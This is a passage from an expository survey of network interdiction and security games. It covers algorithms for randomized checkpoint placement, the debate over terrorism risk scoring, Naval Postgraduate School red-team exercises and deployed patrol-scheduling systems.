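3. Find the defender's best response to the attacker's mixed strategy, searching all possible placements. Add it to the defender's list.
4. Find the attacker's best response to the defender's mixed strategy, searching all possible paths. Add it to the attacker's list.
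5. Stop if neither response improves on the small game's value for that player. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In the earlier inspection game on three parallel roads, an inspector catches an evader with probability 0.5 on roads 1 and 2 and 0.25 on road 3. The algorithm starts with road 1 in both lists.

| Round | Roads on the defender's list | Roads on the attacker's list | Chance of capture in the small game | Improving response |
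| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | The attacker takes road 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | The defender inspects road 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.25 | The attacker takes road 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | The defender inspects road 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.125 | None |

The last small game has the same solution as the full game. Every option in this example ended up on the lists, so the algorithm saved no work. But if each road also had ten inspection sites where the inspector was less likely to catch anyone, none of these sites would ever be a best response, and the algorithm would still finish in five rounds.

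The algorithm must stop, because there are finitely many placements and paths, and every round before the last adds at least one new placement or path. When it stops, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's among all options, including unlisted ones, so the two strategies are an equilibrium of the full game.

In each round, the attacker's best response shows how much the defender's current strategy guarantees, and the defender's best response limits what any strategy could guarantee. In round 3, these lower and upper bounds are 0 and 0.25. On one network of 50 junctions, Jain and colleagues needed about 310 rounds to find the exact solution, but only 210 to narrow the gap between the bounds to 1% of the highest possible target value.

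### How it differs from Benders decomposition

Benders decomposition also starts with a short list and adds the opponent's best responses. In ordinary interdiction, only the opponent's flows or paths need to be listed. The interdictor chooses a single plan, described by one yes-or-no variable per arc, so the master problem can search all the plans without listing them. A mixed strategy needs a separate probability for every plan, so the double oracle algorithm has to list the defender's plans as well. It therefore adds both variables and constraints to the linear program, while Benders decomposition adds only constraints.

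Benders decomposition and the double oracle algorithm also differ in which step is hard. When the interdictor wants to reduce the maximum flow, the master problem in Benders decomposition is an integer program, while the operator's response is easy to find. The double oracle algorithm solves the small game as an easy linear program but needs an integer program to find either player's response.

### Why the best responses are hard to find

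Suppose the attacker uses path P with probability a(P). The defender's best response is to

> maximize Σ a(P) · V(P) · z(P)
>
> subject to z(P) ≤ Σ λ(e), summed over the arcs of P, for every path P on the list
>
> and Σ λ(e) ≤ r,

where λ(e) is 1 if there is a checkpoint on arc e and 0 otherwise, and z(P), which can't exceed 1, shows whether the defender blocks path P. Each arc blocks a particular set of paths. Asking whether r checkpoints can block all of them amounts to asking whether r sets from a given collection can cover every item, which is the NP-complete set cover problem.

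The attacker's problem resembles finding a shortest path, where the length of each arc is the chance of meeting a checkpoint there. But a single placement may have checkpoints on two arcs of the same path, and adding the arc lengths would count that placement's probability twice. The risk added by the next arc therefore depends on which arcs the attacker has already used.

Jain and colleagues prove that this makes the problem NP-hard by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a road network. The puzzle has several requirements, each with three alternatives such as "A is true" or "B is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies at least one alternative in every requirement. In the network, the attacker passes through a series of stages. Each requirement is a stage with three parallel roads, one for each alternative, and each variable, such as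 A, is a stage with two roads, labelled true and false.

The defender has one placement for each value of each variable, such as "A is true", and all placements are equally likely. Each placement blocks every road with its label. Every path uses a true road or a false road for each variable, so at least half of the placements block it. Exactly half block it only if it never uses contradictory labels, and its labels then solve the 3-SAT puzzle. An attacker who could always find the safest path could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

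### From the tip of Mumbai to the whole city

The largest network that Jain and colleagues solved in 2011 covered the southern tip of Mumbai and had 252 junctions. Computing a randomized placement of four checkpoints took more than nine hours. In 2013, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe solved the same problem in 31 seconds in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*.

In most rounds, the algorithm needs only a better response, not the best one. For the defender, a greedy method repeatedly picks the arc that blocks the largest expected loss and removes the paths it blocks. As with roadblocks against random walkers, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. For the attacker, a modified shortest-path search records which placements the path has already met. The algorithm solves an integer program only when one of these shortcuts fails to find an improvement, so the final answer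 is still exact.

On random networks with 50 junctions, the shortcuts reduced the average time from 330 seconds to 4.5. The algorithm needed the exact program in 1.7% of rounds for the defender and 15.8% for the attacker. Without the shortcuts, a starting list of placements on the minimum cut around the most valuable target reduced the time to 77 seconds, but a list of random placements increased it to 435.

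Together, these changes made it possible to solve a road map of the whole city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets:

| Checkpoints | Average time with 4 targets | Average time with 8 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| 10 | 27 seconds | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| 15 | 13 seconds | 1 minute 41 seconds |

Five checkpoints are much harder to place than one or fifteen, presumably because a single checkpoint leaves few good options and fifteen are enough to seal off the most valuable targets. Iwashita and colleagues used a more detailed map of Mumbai, with 21,132 nodes, and their own implementation of the algorithm often failed to finish overnight with five checkpoints. They also found that small changes, such as moving a target, could greatly change the running time.

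The method first shrinks the map. It uses minimum cuts around the targets most at risk to choose a small set of streets where a checkpoint might be worthwhile. The attacker can drive freely along all other streets, so the method merges the junctions at either end of each one. The resulting network is small, and its size depends mainly on the number of targets. Every problem that had stalled the earlier algorithm on the Mumbai map then took 10 to 30 seconds to solve, including 10 seconds to load the data.

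Any defence of the small network gives the same protection on the full map, but there may be a better one that uses other streets. In more than 7,000 random grid problems small enough to check, the method found the best defence 99% of the time, and its worst result allowed 13% more expected damage than the best defence.

### When checkpoints can fail

All these city-scale results assume that a checkpoint always catches an attacker who passes through it. *Network Security Games with Probabilistic Evasion* (2017) instead gives each arc two evasion probabilities, one with a checkpoint and one without, as in the earlier smuggling models. The defender still places checkpoints at random.

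The paper proves that ignoring failures can make a defence arbitrarily worse than the best one. The following example uses an idea similar to the one in its proof. One road leads from the entry point to a junction, where separate roads continue to a target worth 1 and a target worth 0.01. Another road leads directly from the entry point to a third target, also worth 0.01. The defender has two checkpoints. A checkpoint on the road to the junction stops only 1% of attackers, but a checkpoint anywhere else stops every attacker.

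A defender who assumes that all checkpoints work will guard the road to the junction and the direct road, since this would then protect every target. But the attacker can drive through the checkpoint on the road to the junction and reach the most valuable target 99% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.99. The defender should instead always guard the last road to that target and use the other checkpoint to guard each of the small targets half the time. This reduces the expected loss to 0.005, which is 1/198 as much. The ratio between the two losses can be arbitrarily large if the weak checkpoint is less reliable and the small targets are worth less.

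The average error was smaller in tests on random networks with 15 and 20 nodes, but still substantial. The attacker had an 80% to 90% chance of passing an unguarded arc and a 60% to 70% chance of passing a guarded one. Defences computed on the assumption that the attacker is always stopped at a checkpoint and never elsewhere achieved only about half of the possible improvement over having no checkpoints. They did better when checkpoints were more reliable.

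One problem with the simpler model is that it ignores route length. If every arc carries some risk, a long route is already dangerous for the attacker, so the defender can concentrate on the short ones. The simpler model also treats a second checkpoint on the same path as useless, although two checkpoints that each halve the attacker's chances together reduce them to a quarter.

The double oracle algorithm still works in this game, but the best responses are more complicated. To calculate an attacker's chance of getting through on a path, the program sends one unit of flow along it and multiplies the flow by the evasion probability at each arc. If the evasion probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, then 0.126 units arrive, so the attacker has a 12.6% chance of getting through.

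An earlier version of *Network Security Games with Probabilistic Evasion* also allows for errors in these probabilities by assuming that a limited number of arcs are easier to cross than expected. It uses Benders decomposition inside the double oracle algorithm to find the defender's best response. It could solve problems with up to 30 nodes and two checkpoints in a reasonable time, whereas the Mumbai problem has thousands of junctions. The 2026 sensor tests by Lin and colleagues used networks of at most eight nodes.

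### Smugglers who split their cargo

In *Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow* (2016), Guo, An and colleagues model a drug cartel that can send goods along many roads at once. The defender chooses at random which checkpoints to open, and each open checkpoint stops a fixed share of the illegal traffic that passes through it. A road's capacity is the most that the smugglers can send along it without arousing suspicion. The model is similar to random interdiction without rerouting, except that its checkpoints can miss some of the traffic.

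In the double oracle algorithm, each item on the smugglers' list would be a complete flow, which is slow to find and hard to represent. Guo and colleagues list single paths instead and let the linear program combine them into a flow. If g(y, P) is the share of traffic on path P that gets past placement y, the program is to

> minimize Σ u(e) · w(e)
>
> subject to Σ q(y) · g(y, P) ≤ Σ w(e), summed over the arcs of P, for every path P on the list.

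Here w(e) is the dual weight on the capacity u(e) of arc e. Each round adds the placement that stops as much of the current flow as possible and the path that most violates its constraint.

The problem of finding that placement is NP-hard in general. But if removing the smugglers' destination turns the network into a tree, a method that works through the branches one at a time solves the problem in polynomial time, which leaves the planner with one hard subproblem instead of two.

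On random networks that resembled highways, the full linear program ran out of memory before reaching 30 nodes. The double oracle algorithm could not solve 50-node networks, or the densest 40-node networks, within 30 minutes. The new method solved 60-node networks with more than 40 possible checkpoints and enough staff to open about 20. That is close to the scale of the real problem on the US border with Mexico, where the Border Patrol had 39 tactical checkpoints in 2009 but could staff only a few at a time.

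### Patrols that have to drive

In the games so far, the defender can put a checkpoint anywhere, but a patrol car has to drive from one place to the next. In *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024), Černý, Ling and colleagues model both players as moving along routes over a series of time steps. They make one copy of the map for the start and one for each time step, and each arc leads from a place in one copy to a place in the next that the player can reach in one step. A map with 87 junctions and 20 time steps becomes a network with at most 87 · 21 = 1,827 nodes, even though the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of steps.

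How hard the game is to solve depends on what happens when the players meet. If the attacker pays a fine each time and carries on, as a speeding driver might, the defender needs only the probability of each move. The players choose independently, so the probability of a given pair of moves, one by each player, is the product of their separate probabilities. These products give the expected total fine, and a linear program finds the best strategies in polynomial time.

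If the attack ends the first time the patrol meets the attacker, the probability of each move is no longer enough to determine his chance of escape. Suppose an attacker has to cross two stretches of country, each with an upper and a lower road. A patrol tosses a coin to choose the upper or lower roads for both stretches. An attacker who does the same escapes half the time. If he tosses a new coin for each stretch, he uses each road with the same probability as before but escapes only a quarter of the time. If he survives the first stretch on the upper road, he can infer that the patrol is on the lower roads, so he should stay on the upper road for the second.

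Černý and colleagues prove that finding a best response in this second kind of game is NP-hard, and they use the double oracle algorithm to solve the game approximately. They tested the algorithm on real maps. The largest, of the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, has 721 junctions, and in that game one side delivers supplies while the other tries to intercept them. On the map of Lower Manhattan, limiting each search for a best response to one second made the algorithm up to about three times faster.

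The best strategies used a tiny fraction of the available routes, so the size of the game did not reliably predict the running time. In a game about poaching in a New York state park, with around ten billion routes, giving the players more time sometimes made the problem easier to solve, because the poacher could then reach a spot so rich in animals that he almost always went there, which left little to randomize.

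### Attackers who make mistakes

The defences above assume that the attacker always finds his best option. In the earlier example of the airport terminal and the railway station, the defender guards the terminal two thirds of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. The expected loss is 1.33 if he attacks the terminal, as the defender assumes, but rises to 3.67 if he chooses between the targets by coin toss.

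The model that Gutfraind and colleagues used for their imperfect evader in 2010 also works with payoffs. The attacker chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(U/μ), where U is his expected payoff from that option and a larger μ makes his choices more erratic. With μ = 1, the guard should spend only about 46% of the time at the terminal. The attacker then strongly prefers the terminal, and the expected loss is 2.43.

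*Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to whole routes. The attacker can visit several critical sites on the way to his destination, and U is the sum of his payoffs along the route. The defender chooses the coverage probability of each site. Mai, Bose and colleagues state that existing interdiction models assume perfectly rational opponents, but this overlooks the 2010 model of an evader facing fixed interdictions.

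The attacker now uses every route with some probability, so a list of a few good routes is not enough. Fortunately, routes with a common ending can share most of the calculation. Let v(i) be the attacker's payoff at node i. The sum of exp(U/μ) over all routes from node i to the destination is

> Z(i) = exp(v(i)/μ) · Σ Z(j), summed over the nodes j that he can reach next,

with Z equal to 1 at the destination. If a route passes through 20 stages with a choice of two sites at each, there are more than a million routes but only 40 sites, each of which needs one such calculation. A similar sum for the routes from the origin to each site then gives the probability that the attacker visits it.

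The defender can use these sums to calculate how a small change in each coverage probability would affect the result, then repeatedly adjust the probabilities in the direction that improves it most. This gradient method is fast, but it may stop at a strategy that is better than all nearby ones and still far from the best.

To get a guarantee, Mai and colleagues solve a simpler problem that ignores every route through more than one critical site. They prove that the gradient method finds the best strategy for this problem when payoffs are linear in the coverage probabilities. The solution is also good for the original problem if the ignored routes matter little, as when the critical sites are far apart. Two numbers, β₁ and β₂, measure how much the ignored routes could weigh relative to the others, for the worst single site and overall. If the defender's payoffs are never negative, the strategy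 achieves at least

> 1 / ((1 + β₁) · (1 + β₂))

of the best possible result. If both numbers are 0.1, this is 83%. If travel between sites is easy, the numbers can be large and the guarantee is worth little.

### Learned strategies

Machine learning can replace the exact search for a best response. A method that Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017 still keeps a list of strategies for each player and solves a small game restricted to those strategies. But it finds each new strategy by reinforcement learning, which improves a player's decisions by trial and error over many simulated games. Mai and colleagues cite work by Xue and colleagues in 2021 and 2022 on scaling up network security games with techniques from game theory and machine learning.

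Learning methods can handle games that are too large for integer programs, but they have no reliable test for when to stop. When an exact search finds no better response, none exists, but a learned player may miss one because it needs more training. Černý and colleagues consider learning methods less suited to high-stakes security because they rarely guarantee the quality of the strategies they find.

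The game with two stretches of road also shows how a learned player's design can limit it. If the player's decisions depend only on its current location and the roads from both stretches meet at one junction, its next decision can't depend on which road it took, so it can't learn to toss one coin and stick to the result. Černý and colleagues conclude that the player needs its own past moves as an input. A planner could check a learned defence by calculating the attacker's exact best response to it, but that is one of the NP-hard problems that learning was meant to avoid.

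## What has use in practice shown?

In American homeland security, the main rival to interdiction models is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It divides everything that could go wrong into scenarios, then estimates a probability and a consequence for each. The usual version for terrorism scores each possible attack as

> risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

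Threat is the probability that someone attempts the attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Their product is the expected loss. Planners rank targets by expected loss and spend money on them in that order until the budget runs out.

### The case for scoring risks

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used this approach to compare 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The contractor's presentation, reproduced in the department's *Attachments to the DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), described extending the approach from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as "in general straightforward".

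In the same collection, the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defend the method. They concede that attack probabilities are by far the hardest numbers to estimate, but argue that experts can at least compare attacks. Many would agree, for instance, that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier to carry out. Analysts can estimate the probabilities under current defences and revise them whenever the defences change. An earlier study of missile defences for airliners did this, allowing for the possibility that terrorists would give up on missiles once the airliners were protected.

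Risk scores also try to estimate how likely an attack is, which worst-case models don't. An attacker-defender model can find the four power lines that would be most damaging to lose together, but not the chance that anyone will attack them. A government therefore can't use the model alone to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on power lines or on flood walls.

### When the attacker responds

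Suppose experts think the next attack has an 80% chance of hitting a port and a 20% chance of hitting an airport. Either attack would succeed half the time, and a successful one would cause a loss of 10 at the port or 9 at the airport. The scores are 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 for the port and 0.2 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.9 for the airport. Based on these scores, making the port safe should reduce the expected loss from 4.9 to 0.9. But an attacker who sees the defences goes to the airport instead, so the expected loss is 4.5 and the defender gets only a tenth of the predicted reduction.

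Ezell and von Winterfeldt would reply that the experts should now raise the airport's probability. That gives the right answer here, but the experts have to do it for every defence they want to compare. There are more than eight billion ways to protect eight of the test grid's 69 power lines, and Alderson and colleagues point out that nobody has an efficient way to calculate the risk for every set. They cite Golany and colleagues among those who had already argued that fixed probabilities don't suit an intelligent adversary. An interdiction model avoids the problem by computing the attacker's response to each defence it considers.

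Estimating threat, vulnerability and consequence separately causes another error. Suppose guards are present at a site on half of all days, an attack succeeds only when they are absent, and a successful attack causes a loss of 10. If experts expect an attack on half of all days and use the average vulnerability, they estimate a loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 a day. An attacker who watches the site and attacks on every day the guards are away causes an average loss of 5 a day. The formula would also give 5 if the experts used the vulnerability on the days the attacker chooses, but they would first have to work out how he chooses. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that flaws in such methods can undermine their usefulness for allocating resources.

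### What the attacker knows

Keeping the scores secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two attack plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The attacker can carry out only one, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

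Judging by the initial probabilities, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan would work. If he learns that B would fail, he switches to A. These are the expected deaths, worked out from Brown and Cox's figures:

| What the attacker can find out | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
| --- | --- | --- |
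| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work, choosing A if both would | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust planning, which here means defending against both plans because that has the better worst case. But if the attacker can't find out anything, defending against both doubles the expected deaths. If the only uncertainty is whether he can research B, defending against both is better only when the chance that he can is above 62.5%.

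They also suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less of a threat, since an attacker who learns that neither plan would work doesn't attack. In the last row of the table, however, better information raises the expected deaths without any defences from 600,000 to 720,000. The attacker calls off the attack 28% of the time, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds.

Past data can also point the wrong way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has records of about 2,100 attacks of two types but doesn't know that some attackers are elite and others ordinary:

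| Attackers | Type A: successes | Type B: successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is the easier attack for both groups, but it looks harder only because ordinary attackers have made nearly all the attempts at it. The defender therefore concludes that type A is the greater danger and defends against it, expecting anyone who switches to type B to succeed only 11% of the time. If everyone switched to type B and each group kept its success rate, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The elite rate for type B rests on only 11 attacks, so real analysts would have reason to doubt it, but a defender who can't tell the groups apart wouldn't know there was a separate elite rate to question.

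### Two reviews and a reply

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, reviewed the bioterrorism assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to how the assessment represented terrorists. In a draft passage that the Department of Homeland Security quotes, the council wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The council told the department not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults.

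The department responded by having Ezell and von Winterfeldt poll seven prominent risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees, which break a scenario into a branching series of steps, are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using these methods alone and wanted to add others. The poll shows that not everyone in the profession shared the reviewers' view. It is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, because the analysts were asked about the methods in general and were not necessarily familiar with the assessment.

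Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Ezell and von Winterfeldt were polling people about their own paper, which cites work by four of the five supporters. On the other side, Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School, a leading developer of defender-attacker models, sat on the committee that wrote the 2008 review. He also co-wrote the review's appendix on applying those models to terrorism, according to the Center for Infrastructure Defense's *Peer-Reviewed Research*, a list of publications from the school.

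The National Research Council's wider *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), published two years later, was less critical of the formula. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to organize information, but found that only the department's analyses of natural disasters were good enough to support decisions. Nobody had tested the validity and reliability of its other analyses. The committee advised the department to look beyond fixed probabilities for intelligent adversaries, and named game theory, attacker-defender models and Bayesian methods that update probabilities as new observations come in. It also warned against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk, which weakens the argument that risk scores let a government compare power lines with flood walls.

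The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*, where Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample to risk scoring is not evidence that an interdiction model will protect a real power grid. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had reasonably asked in 2008 for the newer methods to be proven through peer-reviewed publications and "impactful applications".

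Citing Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, Brown and Cox also claim that expert forecasts of what foreign leaders and combatants will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. This is a good reason to distrust numbers that experts state confidently, but Tetlock did not test intelligence officers who rank terrorist targets.

### What official policy asks for

US policy had meanwhile begun to emphasize resilience, a system's ability to keep working or recover quickly after damage. The National Strategy for Homeland Security adopted this aim in 2007, and a 2013 presidential directive defined resilience to cover attacks, accidents and natural disasters. Interdiction models suit this aim because they measure how well a damaged system works. But Brown and Cox complained in 2011 that the Department of Homeland Security still required grant applicants to submit tables of threat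 against consequence.

The 2010 review found that some grant formulas were even simpler, mostly using population as a stand-in for risk. The committee asked the department to say so openly, but judged the programmes reasonably well run given the political constraints.

A national security memorandum replaced the 2013 directive in April 2024 and kept risk assessment central to federal planning. In March 2025 an executive order called for a review of that policy and a move from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one, so federal policy was still framed in terms of risk after the dispute over how to calculate it.

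### Students as terrorists

The longest practical record for interdiction models comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where military officers study the vulnerability of real infrastructure. Brown and colleagues reported about 70 of these "red-team" case studies by 2006, and Alderson and colleagues counted more than 150 exercises by 2011. In each exercise, staff and students define a realistic scenario. The students then gather data from public sources only, build a model with advice from staff, and look for the worst attack or the best defence.

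According to an al-Qaeda training manual, recruits could get at least 80% of what they needed to know about an enemy from public sources. Brown and colleagues often found everything needed to plan a devastating attack in such sources. They advise anyone who runs a public website about infrastructure to have an independent team examine the site as an attacker would.

In one exercise, students examined the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, where pipelines carry crude oil from two storage sites to refineries, ports and other pipelines. If nothing were protected, an attacker could stop all the oil by destroying the two sites. Protecting a "backbone" of components that connects the sites to the rest of the network would force an attacker to destroy at least seven other components to cut the output below half. Protecting everything within ten miles of each site would preserve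 three quarters of the output however many attacks there were. Brown and colleagues don't give the cost of either defence, so it isn't clear which is better value.

Another exercise placed patrols and sensors around Yuma, Arizona, to detect someone crossing the border from Mexico. The model gave these chances of detection:

| Security measures | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| No improvements | 4% |
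| One checkpoint, one observation post, two road patrols, one helicopter and sensors on up to 15 road segments, all visible | 7% |
| The same with a second checkpoint | 11% |
| A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the route through the town | 60% |

The last row shows how valuable surprise can be, but only against an infiltrator who still takes the route that used to be safest. Brown and colleagues expect infiltrators to notice the change, and suggest that the planner would then need a game in which both sides randomize. They also warn that the absolute percentages are of doubtful value. The figures come from standard search theory rather than counts of people caught.

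Alderson and colleagues describe a real, unnamed power system and measure the attacker's budget in people. One person can bring down an overhead line, while a substation takes two or more. As the attacking force grows from 1 to 12 people, some substations join the list of best targets and later drop off it.

In a related analysis with ten attackers, the worst attack on the undefended system hits three substations. If one of them is protected, the worst attack hits four different substations instead of the other two. But when Alderson and colleagues solved the model for larger defence budgets, each best defence kept the substations already protected and added one more. The defender could therefore have worked from a priority list in this case, even though the attackers' targets kept changing.

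Trying attacks at random is a poor substitute for solving the model. On the Soviet railway network of 1955, Alderson and colleagues compared the worst attack with 10,000 random ones for each number of targets from one to seven. As the number of targets grew, the random attacks became less likely to come close to the worst one.

### Lessons from the exercises

Brown and colleagues concluded that road networks are very robust, fuel pipelines are very fragile, and most other systems fall in between. Efficient supply chains are also fragile, because a company that removes every redundant link is left with a tree-shaped network, where any single break cuts something off. Adding a few alternative shipping routes or moving spare capacity to a better place can fix this at little expense, whereas reinforcing a power grid is usually costly.

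They also found that the same models can represent opponents who are not terrorists. In 2002 a labour dispute closed the ports on the US west coast, and they judged the closure at least as damaging as the anthrax attacks that had closed postal services in the east the year before. A company planning how to keep its goods moving needs to know which ports could close together, whatever the reason.

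Students and staff have since applied the models to coal shipments through Pittsburgh, jet fuel on Guam, cargo bound for Hawaii and undersea cables. By 2006, two models had also become part of larger military planning systems. One is for positioning missile defences, and the other is for finding the best ways to delay a hostile country's nuclear weapons programme.

These applications meet part of Ezell and von Winterfeldt's challenge by showing that small teams can build detailed models from public data, and that the results often surprise experienced people. They don't show that a defence chosen this way later prevented or reduced any damage. The accounts also come from the people who developed the models. Brown and colleagues report "enthusiastic responses" from companies, but users can be satisfied with a model that hasn't been validated. The 2010 review committee found one risk-scoring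 model needlessly complex and unvalidated, although the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was satisfied with it.

### Does the model behave like the network?

An interdiction model can find the exact worst attack on a modeled network that behaves differently from the real one. Alderson and colleagues complained in 2011 that many researchers assess infrastructure with abstract graphs and never check the results against the models that engineers use. They cite four studies of power grids that essentially ignore the physics of alternating current. They write that such models might be useful, "but we do not know".

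Destroying a power line can increase the power delivered, even when an ordinary flow model predicts a decrease. Suppose two parallel lines, with capacities of 10 and 4, connect a power station to a town. In the flow model, the operator can fill both lines, so 14 units arrive, and destroying the smaller line reduces this to 10. But electricity divides between lines according to their electrical properties, so the operator can't always fill both. If the two lines have the same resistance to the current, each carries half. The smaller line reaches its limit when each carries 4, so only 8 units can arrive. Destroying it lets the larger line carry 10.

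A real operator might discover this and switch the smaller line off, but the example still shows that relying on the flow model could lead an attacker to waste an attack and a defender to waste money protecting the line.

Alderson and colleagues recommend using the model the industry already trusts, such as a power-flow model for a grid, a hydraulic model for water pipes or a traffic model for roads. Their claim that validation is then "essentially automatic" is too strong. Grid operators may run their standard model thousands of times a day to check that they could meet demand after losing any one component. This is good evidence that the model is accurate for small disturbances, but in an interdiction model it is used to predict the effects of losing several components chosen to do damage, which operators rarely see.

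Brown and colleagues also made simplifications in their own grid study. They used a linear approximation of alternating current that the industry accepts for security studies. When calculating the value of protecting a line, their three-stage model also ignored the possibility that losing the line might help. They show that this omission doesn't affect the final answer, because the algorithm recalculates the damage for every defence it proposes. The linear approximation could still affect it, so a careful planner would test the chosen defences and the worst attacks in a full simulation before spending money.

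### Randomized patrols in service

Several agencies have put security games into daily use. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize road checkpoints and dog patrols. A later program, IRIS, assigned US air marshals to flights, and in 2011 the Coast Guard began using PROTECT to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. A group led by Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California developed all three.

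The easiest way to evaluate such a system is to calculate how well its schedule would do against the attacker in the model. This can show that a human scheduler was too predictable, but it relies on the same assumptions about the attacker that were used to make the schedule. PROTECT's developers also compared patrols before and after its introduction, and a Coast Guard team acting as attackers assessed the change. Such a team can notice patterns that the model leaves out, but it can't show whether real attackers watch the patrols or what they want.

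Counting attacks does little to show whether a defense works when attacks are rare. Suppose an airport would be attacked once every ten years on average, and new patrols halve that rate. If attacks occur independently, the chance of ten years without an attack is 37% without the patrols and 61% with them. After ten such years, someone who first thought the patrols equally likely to halve the rate or do nothing should be only 62% confident that they work.

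A high accuracy score can be just as uninformative. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system meant to predict international crises with 80% accuracy. The system's developers could come close to their targets with a simple model that relied on what had happened in the previous period. Such a model is right most of the time because most situations don't change, but it misses every new conflict.

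Comparing protected places with unprotected ones can overstate the benefit of protection because, as with the port and the airport, attackers may move to the unprotected place. Suppose two airports would each suffer one attack, and patrols at one drive its attacker to the other. The protected airport then has no attacks and the other has two, so the patrols look highly effective even though the total hasn't changed. An evaluator would have to count attacks everywhere the attacker might go.

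Detectors for smuggled nuclear material raise a similar difficulty. Inspectors can carry test sources past a detector to measure how often it detects them, which checks one input to the smuggling model. But seizures reveal only the smugglers who were caught, not how many others changed their route.

Frequent offences such as fare evasion are much easier to study than terrorism. A transit agency can randomly choose which days use randomized inspection schedules and which use conventional ones, then compare how many passengers travel without a ticket. Such a trial would test whether inspectors can follow the schedules and whether passengers respond as the model predicts. It would not show that a terrorist, who may watch for months and needs to succeed only once, responds the same way.
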